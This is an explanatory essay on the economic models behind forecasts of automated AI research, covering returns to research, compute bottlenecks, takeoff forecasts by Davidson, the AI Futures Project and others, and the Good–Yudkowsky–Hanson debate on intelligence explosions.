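# Models of research progress behind forecasts of automated AI research

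## What must a forecast of automated AI research assume about discovery?

Automated AI research means AI systems doing the work of AI researchers: choosing problems, designing and running experiments, and interpreting the results. In 1964 the early computer scientist I. J. Good wrote that the first machine smarter than a human would bring on an "intelligence explosion" (quoted in *When AI Builds AI*, Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026). Companies have now automated part of this research. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026) report in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* that AI systems wrote a low single-digit percentage of approved code at Anthropic in January 2025 and more than 80 percent in May 2026. But code is only one part of research, and forecasts of what happens when AI takes over the rest range from an early plateau to years of progress compressed into months.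 Forecasters differ in large part because they hold different beliefs about what a discovery requires.

### One improvement, from idea to adoption

*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) divides AI research into four steps: generating and ranking ideas, designing experiments (including writing the code), running them, and analysing the results. Muon, a recent improvement, went through these steps several times.

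Muon is an optimizer, the rule for adjusting a model's weights at each step of training. AdamW, the usual choice, sizes the adjustment of each weight separately. In *Muon*, Jordan, Jin and colleagues (2024) proposed treating a whole matrix of weights at once and evening out the adjustment so that a few directions don't dominate. The idea, which built on an earlier optimizer called Shampoo, came from thinking, but it also needed fast code. The evening-out happens at every training step, so a slow implementation would cancel the gain. Theirs adds less than 3 percent to the running time.

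Owen (2024) interviewed eight researchers for *Interviewing AI researchers on automation of AI R&D*, and their descriptions suggested that coding and debugging take more of their time than coming up with hypotheses. One of them raised the problem of telling, when an AI agent reports that a method failed, whether the method failed or the agent made a mistake. Faster coding does not solve this problem.

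The first tests of Muon used little compute. Small models trained with it learned over 30 percent more from the same amount of text. But small tests can exaggerate a new method's advantage, and later work on Muon shows two ways this happens. First, a test can stop too early. In *Depth and Scale in the Sub-150M Regime* (2026), which trained a model of 110 million parameters, Muon's lead over AdamW in perplexity (a measure of how badly a model predicts text) fell from 26 percent after 1,000 steps to about 1 percent by the end, although a gain on science questions survived. Second, a test can compare methods carelessly. In *Tune the Baseline First*, Xin (2026) re-examined a proposed refinement of Muon. When both versions used the same settings, the older one needed 1.52 times as much compute to do as well. When Xin tuned both with equal care, it needed only 1.03 times as much.

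Large companies guard against such mistakes by testing each proposed change on a series of ever larger models, called a "scaling ladder". Microsoft AI's *MAI-Thinking-1* (2026) describes one whose lower rungs run from 365 million to 6.1 billion active parameters (the ones a model uses for each word fragment, or token, it processes). The team fits a curve of prediction error against compute for the existing design, then uses it to estimate how much compute that design would need to match the new one. It repeats this at several sizes because gains often shrink as models grow. Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) describes a similar procedure and, as rules of thumb, treats differences under 5 percent as noise and models under half a billion active parameters as too small to reveal much. Xin's largest model had 15 million, so the tuned result of 1.03 is better evidence about how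 to compare optimizers than about what the refinement would do for a commercial model. However, Xin found that the surviving share of the gain grew with model size, from about 10 to 21 percent, though the results at larger sizes come from single runs.

Researchers need judgement even when the measurements are clean. Microsoft AI's team tried a different arrangement of the network's layers that was 3 percent better for the same number of calculations, but rejected it because it trained more slowly on their hardware. Choosing the score also took judgement, and the one they used gave coding half the weight.

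Jingyuan Liu and colleagues tested Muon at large scale in 2025. According to *MuonAll* (2025), they scaled the method up by adding weight decay, which steadily shrinks the weights, and by adjusting the size of the updates. They then trained a 16-billion-parameter model on 5.7 trillion tokens. Other developers have since adopted Muon for larger models. The *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026) describes a 400-billion-parameter model trained with Muon on 17 trillion tokens, and Xin notes that Microsoft used it for MAI-Base-2, which has 2.8 trillion parameters. Reflection AI, however, trained its 501-billion-parameter model, Beam, with a relative of AdamW.

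### Efficiency, labour and compute in small numbers

Forecasters reduce stories like this one to a few quantities. The output is usually algorithmic efficiency, the inverse of the training compute needed to reach a given capability, so it doubles when the compute needed halves. *Muon: Training and Trade-offs with Latent Attention and MoE* (2025) reports that Muon needed 48 to 52 percent of the compute AdamW used to reach any given level of prediction error, which is about one doubling. Most changes are far smaller. Five changes that each raise efficiency by 15 percent also add up to one doubling (1.15 to the fifth power is 2.01), provided they do not interfere with each other.

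One input is cognitive labour, the thinking that goes into research, whether people or AI do it. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate how much AI could supply by dividing the roughly 10 trillion tokens that OpenAI's computers can generate daily by the about 500,000 that a model uses to do a day's worth of research. The result is the equivalent of 20 million researchers, give or take a factor of ten. This estimate holds only if AI reaches expert level at running costs like today's.

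The other input is experimental compute, the computing power used to test research ideas rather than to run AI researchers or train the final model. On a scaling ladder, larger models are also trained on proportionally more text, so the compute needed rises roughly with the square of model size. On Microsoft AI's ladder, the 6.1-billion-parameter model takes about 280 times as much compute as the 365-million-parameter one.

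Cognitive labour and experimental compute draw on the same chips. A company with 1,000 chips might use 600 to train its next model, 300 to run experiments and 100 to run automated researchers. If it moves 100 chips from experiments to researchers, it doubles its cognitive labour but cuts its experimental compute by a third, leaving one experimental chip per researcher chip instead of three. Whether the move helps depends on what was limiting the company's research.

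### Why the loop speeds up, holds steady or fades

In the feedback loop, better AI does more research, and that research produces better AI. Suppose AI systems do all of a company's research and its stock of chips stays fixed. If they find a way to run the same AI on half the computing power, the company can run twice as many automated researchers to look for the next improvement. The loop can run quickly in software because a company can put a better model to work almost at once, whereas better chips require years of manufacturing and construction.

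Now suppose 100 automated researchers need 12 months to double efficiency, and each doubling of efficiency doubles their number. For simplicity, their number changes only when a doubling is complete. The first doubling then takes 1,200 researcher-months. How long the second takes depends on how much harder it is.

| Effort for each doubling, relative to the one before | First | Second | Third | Fourth |
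|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5 times | 12 months | 9 months | 6.8 months | 5.1 months |
| 2 times | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months | 12 months |
| 3 times | 12 months | 18 months | 27 months | 40.5 months |

In the top row, the workforce grows faster than the difficulty, and progress accelerates. In the middle row, the two cancel out. In the bottom row, progress continues but slows, even though the company has eight times as many researchers in the fourth round as in the first. Forecasters' growth equations express this balance as the returns to research, which is the number of times efficiency doubles when cumulative research effort doubles. Progress accelerates only if this value is above one.

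The table makes two assumptions. The first is that efficiency can stand in for the number of researchers, which is reasonable if the gain comes from running AI more cheaply. But algorithmic efficiency concerns training, and cheaper training gives the company better AI researchers for the same money rather than more of them. Chan, Winter and colleagues concede that nobody knows how to convert one into the other. The second assumption is that progress slows only because ideas become harder to find. The same authors also name shortages of compute and data, tasks that resist automation, and processes that take time, such as training runs of three months or more. If every improvement must wait for a three-month run, having a thousand times as many researchers does not shorten the wait.

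A forecaster has to assume how quickly ideas get harder to find, how far extra thinking can replace test runs, which tasks stay with people, and how long a test must last. Some forecasters state these assumptions as numbers, while others adopt them implicitly as part of a general picture of how research works.

### Three accounts of discovery

On the reasoning-driven account, the quantity and quality of thinking are the main limit on discovery, so a large supply of capable automated thinkers would speed it up even if experiments stayed scarce. Reflection AI's work on Beam contains a small example, a correction that can be derived with algebra, without any training runs. Each layer of a network adds its outputs to a running total, which grows with depth and can make training unstable. If the outputs are equal in size and independent of each other, a total of *n* of them grows with the square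 root of *n*, so dividing by that square root keeps its size constant. Beam has 52 layers with two outputs each, so without the correction the total would end up about ten times as large as a single output.

In the experiment-driven account, progress is limited mainly by what researchers can observe and test, and so by experiments and instruments. Toner and colleagues describe the underlying idea as serial experimentation, meaning that in many fields even the best experts cannot find an answer by reasoning alone and must use the result of one trial to design the next. Beam again provides an example. Reflection AI wanted to stop the scores a model uses to weigh earlier words from growing too large. Removing a certain set of adjustable parameters puts a strict mathematical limit on those scores, but when the team tried it, the model performed worse on long texts, so they put the parameters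 back.

Another claim is that research depends on tacit knowledge, which people use but have not put into words and usually learn by practice or from others who have it. If so, an AI system that had read every published paper would still lack some knowledge that working researchers have. Supervising large training runs probably takes knowledge of this kind. These runs spread over many machines, and Chan, Padarath and colleagues describe supervising them as tricky work that relies on heuristics and improvised interventions.

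### What the July 2025 workshop agreed on

In July 2025, the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University held a closed day-and-a-half workshop on automated AI research. Participants came from frontier AI companies, government, academia and civil society, and had very different expectations. They included Thomas Larsen, who co-wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario of very rapid progress, and Sayash Kapoor, who co-wrote *AI as Normal Technology*, which forecasts slower progress.

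They agreed that frontier companies were already using their best models to build the next ones, often before release, and that each new generation took on tasks that had previously needed people. One researcher said that on well-chosen tasks a model did in 30 minutes what would have taken him hours. They also broadly agreed that an intelligence explosion is possible and warrants preparation now.

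Participants disagreed about where this leads. Toner and colleagues traced much of the confusion to four mental models that participants brought to the discussion, often without stating them. In the "explosion" model, AI takes over a growing share of research, and the productivity gain rises from 20 percent to tenfold, a hundredfold and beyond, removing bottlenecks as it grows. In the "fizzle" model, AI automates research in the same way but the returns are lower, so capabilities level off early.

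The third model borrows Amdahl's law from computer science, which says that speeding up some parts of a process helps only until the remaining parts take up most of the time. Suppose a project takes one week of thinking, three of coding and four of waiting for experiments. If AI makes the thinking and coding ten times faster, the project shrinks from eight weeks to 4.4. If AI makes them instantaneous, the project still takes four weeks. In the last model, the "expanding pie", progress may be very fast, but it continues to require new kinds of contribution that only people can make.

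Participants also disagreed about how much automating AI research would affect the world beyond the AI companies. Some thought it obvious that a system able to do AI research would be good at many other things. Others expected each new field to require its own costly data and trial and error, which would delay most of the effect on the wider world.

More evidence did not bring the two sides together, because each could explain the other's best examples in its own terms. The models of the time struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. Those who expected slow progress took this as a sign of limited general intelligence, while those who expected faster progress blamed the software tools around the model and thought the problem would vanish when the tools improved. The two sides also disagreed about the growing list of automated tasks. One side thought each automated task would help automate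 the next. The other suspected that the tasks automated first were the easiest to specify and check, in which case automating them quickly would only mean that progress stalled sooner.

Newer figures have the same limitation. Chan, Winter and colleagues cite an Anthropic measurement in which the share of research and development work that AI completed with only high-level human supervision rose from 1 percent in March 2026 to 26 percent in August. This rise is evidence against the view that automation would stall at helping people write code, but we can't tell from it whether the remaining 74 percent is the same kind of work or a different kind. Toner and colleagues suggest watching whether human researchers keep having to take on new tasks that AI cannot yet do as automation spreads, which would be evidence for a continuing human role.

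## How do the main forecasts turn research effort into progress?

Most numerical forecasts of automated AI research build on an equation that the economist Charles Jones published in 1995, in *R&D-Based Models of Economic Growth*. Up to a constant that sets the units, it reads:

new ideas per year = (research labour)^λ × (stock of ideas)^(1−β)

Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026), in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, apply it to AI by treating algorithmic efficiency as the stock of ideas. A year's new ideas are the efficiency gains from that year's research.

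The exponent λ (lambda) determines how much the output of ideas rises when more researchers work at the same time. If λ were one, twice as many researchers would produce twice as many ideas a year. Economists usually put it lower, because people working in parallel duplicate each other's work, an effect known as "stepping on toes". With λ at 0.5, twice as many researchers produce about 1.4 times as many ideas.

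The exponent β (beta) describes how past discoveries affect the next one. If β were zero, a fixed number of researchers could keep efficiency growing by the same percentage every year. When β is positive, growth slows as efficiency rises. With β at 0.5 and a fixed research staff, efficiency grows about 30 percent more slowly once it has doubled. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that AI researchers have already used up: removing duplicated text from training data, and correcting the balance between model size and the amount of training text.

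*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020), by Nicholas Bloom, Charles Jones and colleagues, found this effect in industries from agriculture to semiconductors, where steady growth required more and more research effort. For AI, though, the supply of researchers could grow far faster than it ever has in other fields. The number of researchers in the United States took about seven decades to grow a hundredfold. Chan, Winter and colleagues estimate that once AI does all AI research, efficiency gains at today's pace would multiply the automated workforce by a hundred in months or years.

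The key quantity for a forecast is the ratio λ/β, the returns to research. When growth is steady, this ratio equals the growth rate of efficiency divided by the growth rate of research effort, so a forecaster can estimate it without measuring λ or β separately. If λ is one, the company whose automated researchers needed 1.5, 2 or 3 times as much effort for each new doubling of efficiency as for the last one would have returns to research of 1.7, 1 or 0.63, respectively.

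### Adding AI to the research staff

Jones's equation takes the research staff as given. Cunningham and colleagues add a loop in which higher efficiency makes AI more capable, more capable AI adds to research effort, and more effort raises efficiency again. They describe each link with an elasticity, the percentage change in an output when one input rises by one percent and the others stay fixed.

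To see when the loop speeds up, suppose efficiency rises by 1 percent while human staff and chips stay the same. The larger stock of ideas changes the yearly output of new ideas by 1−β percent. Better AI also raises research effort by some percentage, and λ times that percentage is the further gain in new ideas. Growth accelerates if the two gains together exceed 1 percent, because new ideas then grow faster than the stock they add to. Subtracting 1−β from both sides and dividing by β gives the condition:

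returns to research × (effort gained from capability) × (capability gained from efficiency) > 1

If λ and β are both 0.5, for example, the larger stock supplies half a percent, and AI must supply the other half a percent by raising research effort by 1 percent.

Cunningham and colleagues use the term self-sustaining acceleration for AI progress that keeps speeding up with no growth in human labour, computing hardware or other outside inputs. Full automation does not guarantee it, because progress still fades if returns to research are too low. Self-sustaining acceleration can also occur while people still do part of the work.

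### Fifteen percent needed, nine percent observed

To quantify the condition, Cunningham and colleagues measure capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), a single score that the research group Epoch AI calculates from many benchmarks. Among existing models, a tenfold increase in training compute is associated with about 15 more points, which they express as an elasticity of 6.5. They assume that better algorithms raise the score as much as the equivalent increase in compute would, but this may not hold for algorithms that help only in large training runs.

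They use a value of one for the returns to research (ln 3 / ln 3), because algorithmic efficiency has roughly tripled each year, and so have the staff of the leading companies and the supply of chips for experiments. The condition then requires each ECI point to raise research effort by more than 1/6.5, or about 15 percent. One point is the gap between Claude Opus 4.7 and Claude Opus 4.8. Doubling efficiency adds about 4.5 points, and at 15 percent per point, that roughly doubles research effort, which is just enough to double efficiency again.

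The observed figure comes from Anthropic. When Anthropic released its coding agent alongside Claude 3.7 Sonnet in February 2025, studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. Anthropic's engineers later reported working four times as fast with Claude. Claude Opus 4.8 scores 16 points above Claude 3.7 Sonnet, so the gain per point is ln 4 / 16, or about 9 percent. Reaching the threshold over those 16 points would have required a nearly twelvefold speed-up.

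Cunningham and colleagues consider the fourfold figure very likely too high. It also describes the engineers' own work, which is only one of the inputs to research, so the true gain in research effort is probably below 9 percent. The threshold is uncertain too, because the estimates of efficiency growth they cite run from 2.5-fold a year, for the initial training of large models, to tenfold for the whole development process. If research inputs triple in both cases, the required gain per point is 18 percent with 2.5-fold growth and 7 percent with tenfold growth, so a 9 percent gain would be enough only with tenfold growth. Research inputs may also have started to grow faster, which would mean lower returns and so a higher threshold. OpenAI reported in July 2026 that the share of its research compute going to internal coding agents had grown a hundredfold in six months.

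Even if the calibration is right, it does not rule out self-sustaining acceleration soon. The 9 percent gain per point is an average, and Cunningham and colleagues think the gain has been rising. If the entire fourfold speed-up had come in the last eight of the 16 points, each would have added 17 percent, which is above the threshold. AI can also speed research up while the gain is below the threshold, but that speed-up would fade if the numbers of people and chips stopped growing. Both are still growing quickly.

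Crossing the threshold would not guarantee lasting acceleration either, because AI may be able to improve only some of the processes involved in training a model. Cunningham and colleagues therefore expect "growth spurts", in which progress accelerates until the parts that AI cannot improve limit the overall pace, as under Amdahl's law.

### Forecasts on a fixed stock of chips

An early version of this approach is Tom Davidson's *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says about Takeoff Speeds* (2023). Davidson used the human brain to estimate how much effective compute (training compute multiplied by algorithmic efficiency) AI would need to do every task. He then estimated how much less it would need to do a fifth of them. In his model, AI takes over research on software and chips as effective compute grows from the smaller amount to the larger. With his original settings, artificial general intelligence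 (AI that can do almost everything) arrives in 2040. Compute and algorithms have since improved faster than he expected. According to the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), his framework gives dates in the late 2020s or early 2030s with newer data.

In Forethought's *Will AI R&D Automation Cause a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), Daniel Eth and Davidson asked a narrower question, whether progress would accelerate without any new chips if AI could do all AI research. They compared the growth of software efficiency with the growth in the number of human researchers. The compute needed to train systems to a given level had halved every 16 months for image recognition and about every 8 months for language models, with a plausible range of 5 to 14. The cost of running language models had halved every 3.6 months, partly because of cheaper hardware and thinner profit margins.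 They settled on a six-month doubling time for efficiency and concluded that software was probably improving faster than research effort was growing. That doubling time implies returns of 2 if the number of researchers doubles each year, or about 1.3 if it triples.

Eth and Davidson measure research effort by the number of researchers, so they may attribute to people progress that came from extra experiments. They treat limited experimental compute as an obstacle but think it has workarounds, since better algorithms also reduce the compute that experiments need. They could also understate progress, because they measure only gains in efficiency and leave out new abilities, which they think may have mattered more.

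Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, include experiments by modelling research effort as labour^α × (experimental compute)^(1−α). They hold compute fixed and make labour proportional to the level of software. The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute is one, so more labour always helps, though by less and less. Each doubling of software then takes 2^(β−λα) times as long as the one before, and the returns to research become λα/β.

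The added exponent can reverse the conclusion. Suppose that each year software efficiency doubles twice, the number of researchers doubles once, and experimental compute grows 3.3-fold. If labour alone drives progress, returns are two. If labour and compute contribute equally (α = 0.5), returns to the combined effort fall to about 1.5. With compute fixed, only half of that effort responds to more AI researchers, so returns fall to about 0.7 and progress fades. Davidson and Houlden adjust the historical evidence for compute bottlenecks, but also for AI becoming smarter as well as more numerous, and estimate returns of 0.4 to 3.6, with a median of 1.2.

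Davidson and Houlden begin their simulations when AI can replace each human researcher with 30 equally able systems that think 30 times as fast. Their median estimate is that this 900-fold increase in cognitive labour makes software progress only eight times as fast, which implies that λα is about 0.3. With that value and returns of 1.2, each doubling takes only 3 or 4 percent less time than the one before. They also assume that returns fall steadily to zero as software approaches its physical limits, so returns that start at 1.2 drop below one after a sixth of the remaining doublings.

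The central case therefore depends more on the initial jump than on the loop. At eight times the usual pace, nine months bring six years' worth of software progress. Davidson and Houlden attribute half of recent AI progress to software, so they count this as three years of overall progress. They estimate about a 60 percent chance that at least three years of progress happen within one year, and about a 20 percent chance that at least ten do. They call the model a back-of-the-envelope calculation and have little confidence in the exact numbers. Chan, Winter and colleagues report central estimates of returns between 1.2 and 1.9 in three subfields of AI. If returns stayed that high after full automation and nothing else slowed progress, its pace would rise tenfold within about a year and a half.

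Tadepalli objects that Jones's equation counts all research in the same units, which implies that enough first-year computer science students could do better AI research than Alec Radford, who led the development of OpenAI's first GPT models. Tadepalli separates the share of research tasks that AI can do at all from the amount of research it does per chip on those tasks. Both have to improve fast enough. If AI can do half the tasks, Tadepalli's assumptions imply that even an unlimited supply of it would raise research capacity only about sixfold, because people must still do the rest. If AI learns new tasks but does no more research per chip, a fixed stock of chips has to cover more tasks.

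Tadepalli estimates returns of 3.45 for the range of tasks and 1.07 for efficiency, and progress accelerates in 49 percent of the simulations. Most of the uncertainty that better data could remove is about how fast efficiency is improving. Progress accelerates in none of the fifth of simulations with the slowest efficiency growth, and in 85 percent of the fifth with the fastest. The simulations leave out experimental compute, so the 49 percent figure does not include any slowdown from a shortage of experiments.

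### Coding first, then judgement

The AI Futures Project, whose members wrote *AI 2027*, divides the automation of AI research into three stages. In the first, AI takes over coding, until it could replace a company's entire coding staff. In the second, it acquires research taste, the skill of choosing problems, designing informative experiments and drawing the right conclusions from them. Once its taste matches the best human researcher's, it can do all the research, and in the third stage it improves itself. Automated coding lets a company set up experiments faster, but it soon runs out of compute to run them on. Further progress then depends on learning more from each experiment.

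The group's main test for an intelligence explosion is whether improvements in taste alone would make each doubling of AI's contribution to research speed come sooner than the last. With the group's median settings, each doubling would take about 20 percent longer than the last. In 38 percent of simulations, the doublings sped up. Progress can still be fast even when they don't, because the model also allows for new chips.

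The group's earlier model, behind *AI 2027*, left out part of the Jones equation. It implicitly treated efficiency gains as getting no harder to find, and it counted labour as the only research input. At median settings, it predicted a superhuman coder in January 2027. The December 2025 version predicted one in December 2031. About two years of the difference came from allowing for ideas getting harder to find, together with lower estimates of how much AI helps before a superhuman coder arrives. Adding experimental compute accounted for about one more year.

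One of that version's 33 parameters determines whether successive doublings of AI's time horizon get easier. The time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long a skilled person takes, that AI can complete with a given reliability. Changing that parameter alone could move the predicted arrival of fully automated coding from 2028 to 2049, according to *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems. METR offered an alternative with eight parameters.

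The AI Futures Project has since revised its forecasts several times. In its *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for automated coding moved from late 2029 to mid-2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) reduced the forecasts' reliance on time horizons by adding two other measures, AI companies' revenue and how much AI speeds up their programmers. All three measures gave similar dates. The update also accounted for the time a company needs to train a new model before it can benefit from better algorithms, which made very fast takeoffs less likely.

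A larger revision followed METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate, though it would not have been surprised by anything from 1.3 to 3 times, and guessed that AI caused perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026), in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, take this to mean that AI alone made progress 1.7 times as fast. Less than three months earlier, even their most aggressive forecast had put the chance of such a speedup below 4 percent. They now all expect an AI that matches the best human researchers in 2027, unless companies or governments deliberately slow down.

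Cotra (2026) observes in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* that if the acceleration compounds, a simple extrapolation leads to superintelligence within a year. But a single estimate of today's speed can't show whether the acceleration compounds, because that depends on how much research effort each further gain in capability adds and how much harder the next gain is to find. Outsiders also can't check the estimate, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, and METR says much of that evidence had several plausible interpretations.

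### Links between software, chips and money

A company that automates its research can still buy chips, and AI can help to design better ones. *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* (Davidson, Halperin, Houlden and Korinek, 2026) allows for this by extending the Jones equation to a network of research sectors, where advances in one can speed up research in others. For example, a 1 percent advance in software or chip design might raise the yearly output of new ideas by 0.6 percent in that sector and by 0.5 percent in the other. On its own, each sector's progress would slow down, because its output of ideas would rise by less than 1 percent for each 1 percent advance. If both sectors advance by 1 percent, each produces 1.1 percent more ideas, so progress in both accelerates.

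In Chan, Winter and colleagues' summary of the result, sufficiently fast automation of both software and hardware research could set off an intelligence explosion even if some tasks remain unautomated. Cunningham and colleagues describe a related loop in which more capable AI earns more revenue, which pays for more compute and data. They leave this loop out of their calibration, partly because loops through the wider economy take longer. A software loop too weak to sustain itself could therefore still become part of a stronger but slower loop.

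### Forecasters who look beyond the laboratory

Ege Erdil and Matthew Barnett expect AI to affect the economy mainly by doing ordinary jobs. In Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* (2025), they estimate that formal research and development accounts for about a fifth of the growth in output per worker in the United States since 1988, and investment in equipment and other capital for about half. They attribute the rest to factors such as better management, learning by doing and the spread of existing knowledge.

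Erdil and Barnett also doubt that AI research can accelerate on a fixed stock of chips. If researchers' effort were the only input, they would consider self-sustaining acceleration about as likely as not. However, experimental compute and software efficiency have both grown three- to fourfold a year, which suggests to them that experiments contributed to the efficiency gains. If thinking cannot easily replace experiments, the acceleration stalls when compute runs short. If it can replace them only as easily as economists have found that labour and capital replace each other in American manufacturing, the acceleration would stall before efficiency had improved tenfold. Erdil and Barnett admit that their evidence is weak and that AI research could be an exception.

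Erdil and Barnett also argue that AI will take over much ordinary work before it takes over research. They judged that abstract reasoning alone would suffice for only six of 14 tasks that medical scientists perform, and they found similar results for other research jobs. The argument is weaker for AI research, which happens mostly on computers and has many clear measures of success. Companies have already automated a good deal of it. Erdil and Barnett also noted that earlier automation of programming had not dramatically accelerated science. METR's estimate for Anthropic is evidence against extending that pattern to AI research, but it comes from a time when chip supply was growing rapidly, so it is weak evidence about what happens when the supply is fixed.

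In *AI as Normal Technology*, Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor place the limit later, in deployment. They argue that developers and users learn much of what makes AI useful and reliable only by using it, as makers of self-driving cars did over many years of road testing. Organisations also have to change how they operate. Faster research inside an AI company would do little to speed up this learning, because the learning depends on how quickly people adopt the technology and how much risk they accept. Narayanan and Kapoor give no counterpart to λ or β, so their view is hard to compare numerically with the others.

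### What each forecast assumes

Most of these forecasters' models have no separate term for know-how. Eth, Davidson and Houlden start from AI that can already replace human researchers, so they assume it has whatever unwritten knowledge the job requires.

| Forecast | Limiting input | Experiments | Know-how | Headline result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Davidson (2023) | Effective compute and tasks AI cannot yet do | An input alongside labour | No separate term | General AI in 2040 at the original settings |
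| Eth and Davidson | Research labour | An obstacle with plausible workarounds | AI has it by assumption | Progress probably accelerates without new chips |
| Davidson and Houlden | Research labour, then the physical limits of software | Fixed compute weakens the gains from labour | AI has it by assumption | About a 60% chance of three years' progress in one |
| AI Futures Project | Experimental compute, once AI does the coding | Better taste gets more from each one | Research taste, a skill that grows with capability | AI matching the best researchers in 2027 (November 2026 update) |
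| Davidson and colleagues (2026) | The combined strength of links between sectors | Better chips make more of them possible | No separate term | Fast automation of software and chip research could be explosive |
| Cunningham and colleagues | Whichever input is scarcest | One part of research effort | Lack of taste may hold AI back | About 9% per ECI point, against 15% needed |
| Tadepalli | The slower of efficiency and range of tasks | Outside the model | Implicit in the tasks AI cannot do | Acceleration in 49% of simulations |
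| Erdil and Barnett | Compute and physical work | Thinking cannot easily replace them | Learning by doing across the economy | Broad automation matters more than automated research |
| Narayanan and Kapoor | Experience from real use | Deployment is itself a test | Organisations acquire it through use | Gradual change over decades |

### What forecasters said in 2025

People who forecast without committing to one equation gave lower odds of a rapid acceleration. *Forecasting the impacts of AI R&D acceleration* (2025), a pilot survey that METR ran with the Forecasting Research Institute, surveyed eight people with experience in AI research or AI forecasting and ten "superforecasters", people with outstanding records in forecasting competitions. It asked for the probability that, in some two-year period before 2029, effective compute would grow by at least the same factor as it did in the six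 years from the beginning of 2018 to the beginning of 2024. Progress that used to take a year would then take four months. The median answer was 20 percent among the experts and 8 percent among the superforecasters.

These figures are not directly comparable with Davidson and Houlden's 60 percent. Davidson and Houlden assume that AI has already automated AI research, set no deadline and hold compute fixed. METR's respondents had to judge whether automation would come in time, since the last two-year period that could count covers 2027 and 2028. Growth in compute also counted towards the total, although both groups of respondents thought it unlikely to speed up much. They expected any rapid acceleration to come from improvements made after a model's initial training.

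METR also asked how the answers would change if AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month. The experts' median barely moved, to 20.5 percent, while the superforecasters' more than doubled, to 18 percent. Better-than-human scores on a set of day-long research tasks would have changed neither group's forecasts much, since many already expected such scores by 2027. The surveyed experts thought a threefold acceleration more likely than not if a panel of experts agreed that AI could replace human researchers, but some superforecasters remained much more sceptical. The medians are only a rough guide to what forecasters thought in 2025, because there were 18 respondents and some of them differed by several orders of magnitude on some questions. All of them answered more than a year before METR's assessment of Anthropic.

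## What is the case that reasoning can drive discovery by itself?

Eth and Davidson think AI research would probably accelerate even with a fixed stock of chips. This would require extra thinking to keep producing discoveries without a matching increase in compute for experiments. The argument that this is possible goes back to I. J. Good, who did not include experiments in it.

### Machines that design better machines

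In *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata*, Good (1959) predicted that people would use a good enough machine to design a better one, and would then hand over all the problems of science and technology to machines. In his better-known 1965 version, he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any person at every intellectual activity. He argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design even better ones, and an "intelligence explosion" would "unquestionably" follow.

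Cunningham and colleagues object to the last step of Good's argument, because each new design may be harder to find than the one before. An earlier step is also doubtful, because Good treats design as purely intellectual and says nothing about the building and testing that show whether a design works. Muon's inventors had a sound idea and fast code, but only much larger training runs showed that the method worked at commercial scale.

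Eliezer Yudkowsky, an AI theorist at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, set out to make Good's argument quantitative. His *Intelligence Explosion Microeconomics* (2013) begins with the first nuclear reactor, built in Chicago in 1942. Each neutron in it led to 1.0006 new ones on average, so the reaction grew. The reaction took two minutes to double because about 0.6 percent of the neutrons came out late, from decaying fragments of split atoms. Without those late neutrons, the average would have been 0.9946 and the reaction would have died out. If all the neutrons had come out at once, the reaction would have doubled every tenth of a second.

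Yudkowsky suggests that slow steps, such as building new instruments, might hold back an intelligence explosion. If a cycle of AI improvements would fade without certain slow experiments, those experiments limit its speed, even if they are a tiny part of the work.

### How much a strong reasoner could infer

Yudkowsky's short story *That Alien Message* is about how little evidence a good reasoner might need. In a world where the average person has an IQ of 140, stars begin to flicker in a pattern that carries one bit per second. The flickering stops after about seven weeks and 4.2 million bits. Scientists study the data for the next ten years and arrive at two main theories: that the bits form a picture of objects in five-dimensional space, or that they encode a cellular automaton, a grid whose cells change according to simple rules. Then a new picture starts to arrive, and its first 128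 bits rule out the leading automaton theories. The scientists have to make major revisions to the surviving theory after the third picture, but the fifth looks almost exactly as they expected.

Yudkowsky argues that human scientists extract very little of what their data imply. He thinks a superintelligence watching an apple fall through a webcam would be considering general relativity by the third frame, though perhaps not as its leading hypothesis. Information theory allows for something like this. One bit can be expected to rule out at most half of the remaining possibilities, so picking one hypothesis from a million equally likely ones takes about 20 bits if each is perfectly informative, and a single video frame contains far more bits than that.

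But a bit of data helps a reasoner choose between hypotheses only if they predict different values for it. At the Earth's surface, general relativity's predictions differ from Newton's by roughly one part in a billion, which no webcam could detect. The video might lead a strong reasoner to think of general relativity, but it would not show that the theory was better than Newton's. In the story, too, the humans use new pictures to settle questions that a decade of thought had left open. When they finally act in the aliens' world, they do it by studying the aliens' experiments and ordering materials from the aliens' laboratories.

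*Think Twice* (2013) gives real-world examples. In one study, half the participants recognised Napoleon in a portrait of only 42 pixels, or about 168 bits. This is weaker evidence than it seems, because the participants only had to pick him out from faces they already knew. The hot-air balloon is a better example. The ancient Egyptians, Greeks and Romans had the technology to make one, but the first recorded flight was in 1783.

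### Hanson's reply: thousands of small insights

In 2008 the economist Robin Hanson debated Yudkowsky in blog posts later collected as *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate* (Hanson and Yudkowsky, 2013). Hanson's main example was Douglas Engelbart, who proposed in 1962 that a team could use computers to build tools that would help it build better tools. By 1968 his team could demonstrate the mouse, hypertext and video conferencing, but these tools did not make it much faster at inventing new ones. The team lost most of its funding in the early 1970s and broke up. Hanson doubts that seeing today's software would have helped the team much, because a useful tool also takes thousands of small insights, which usually come from a large community of builders and users.

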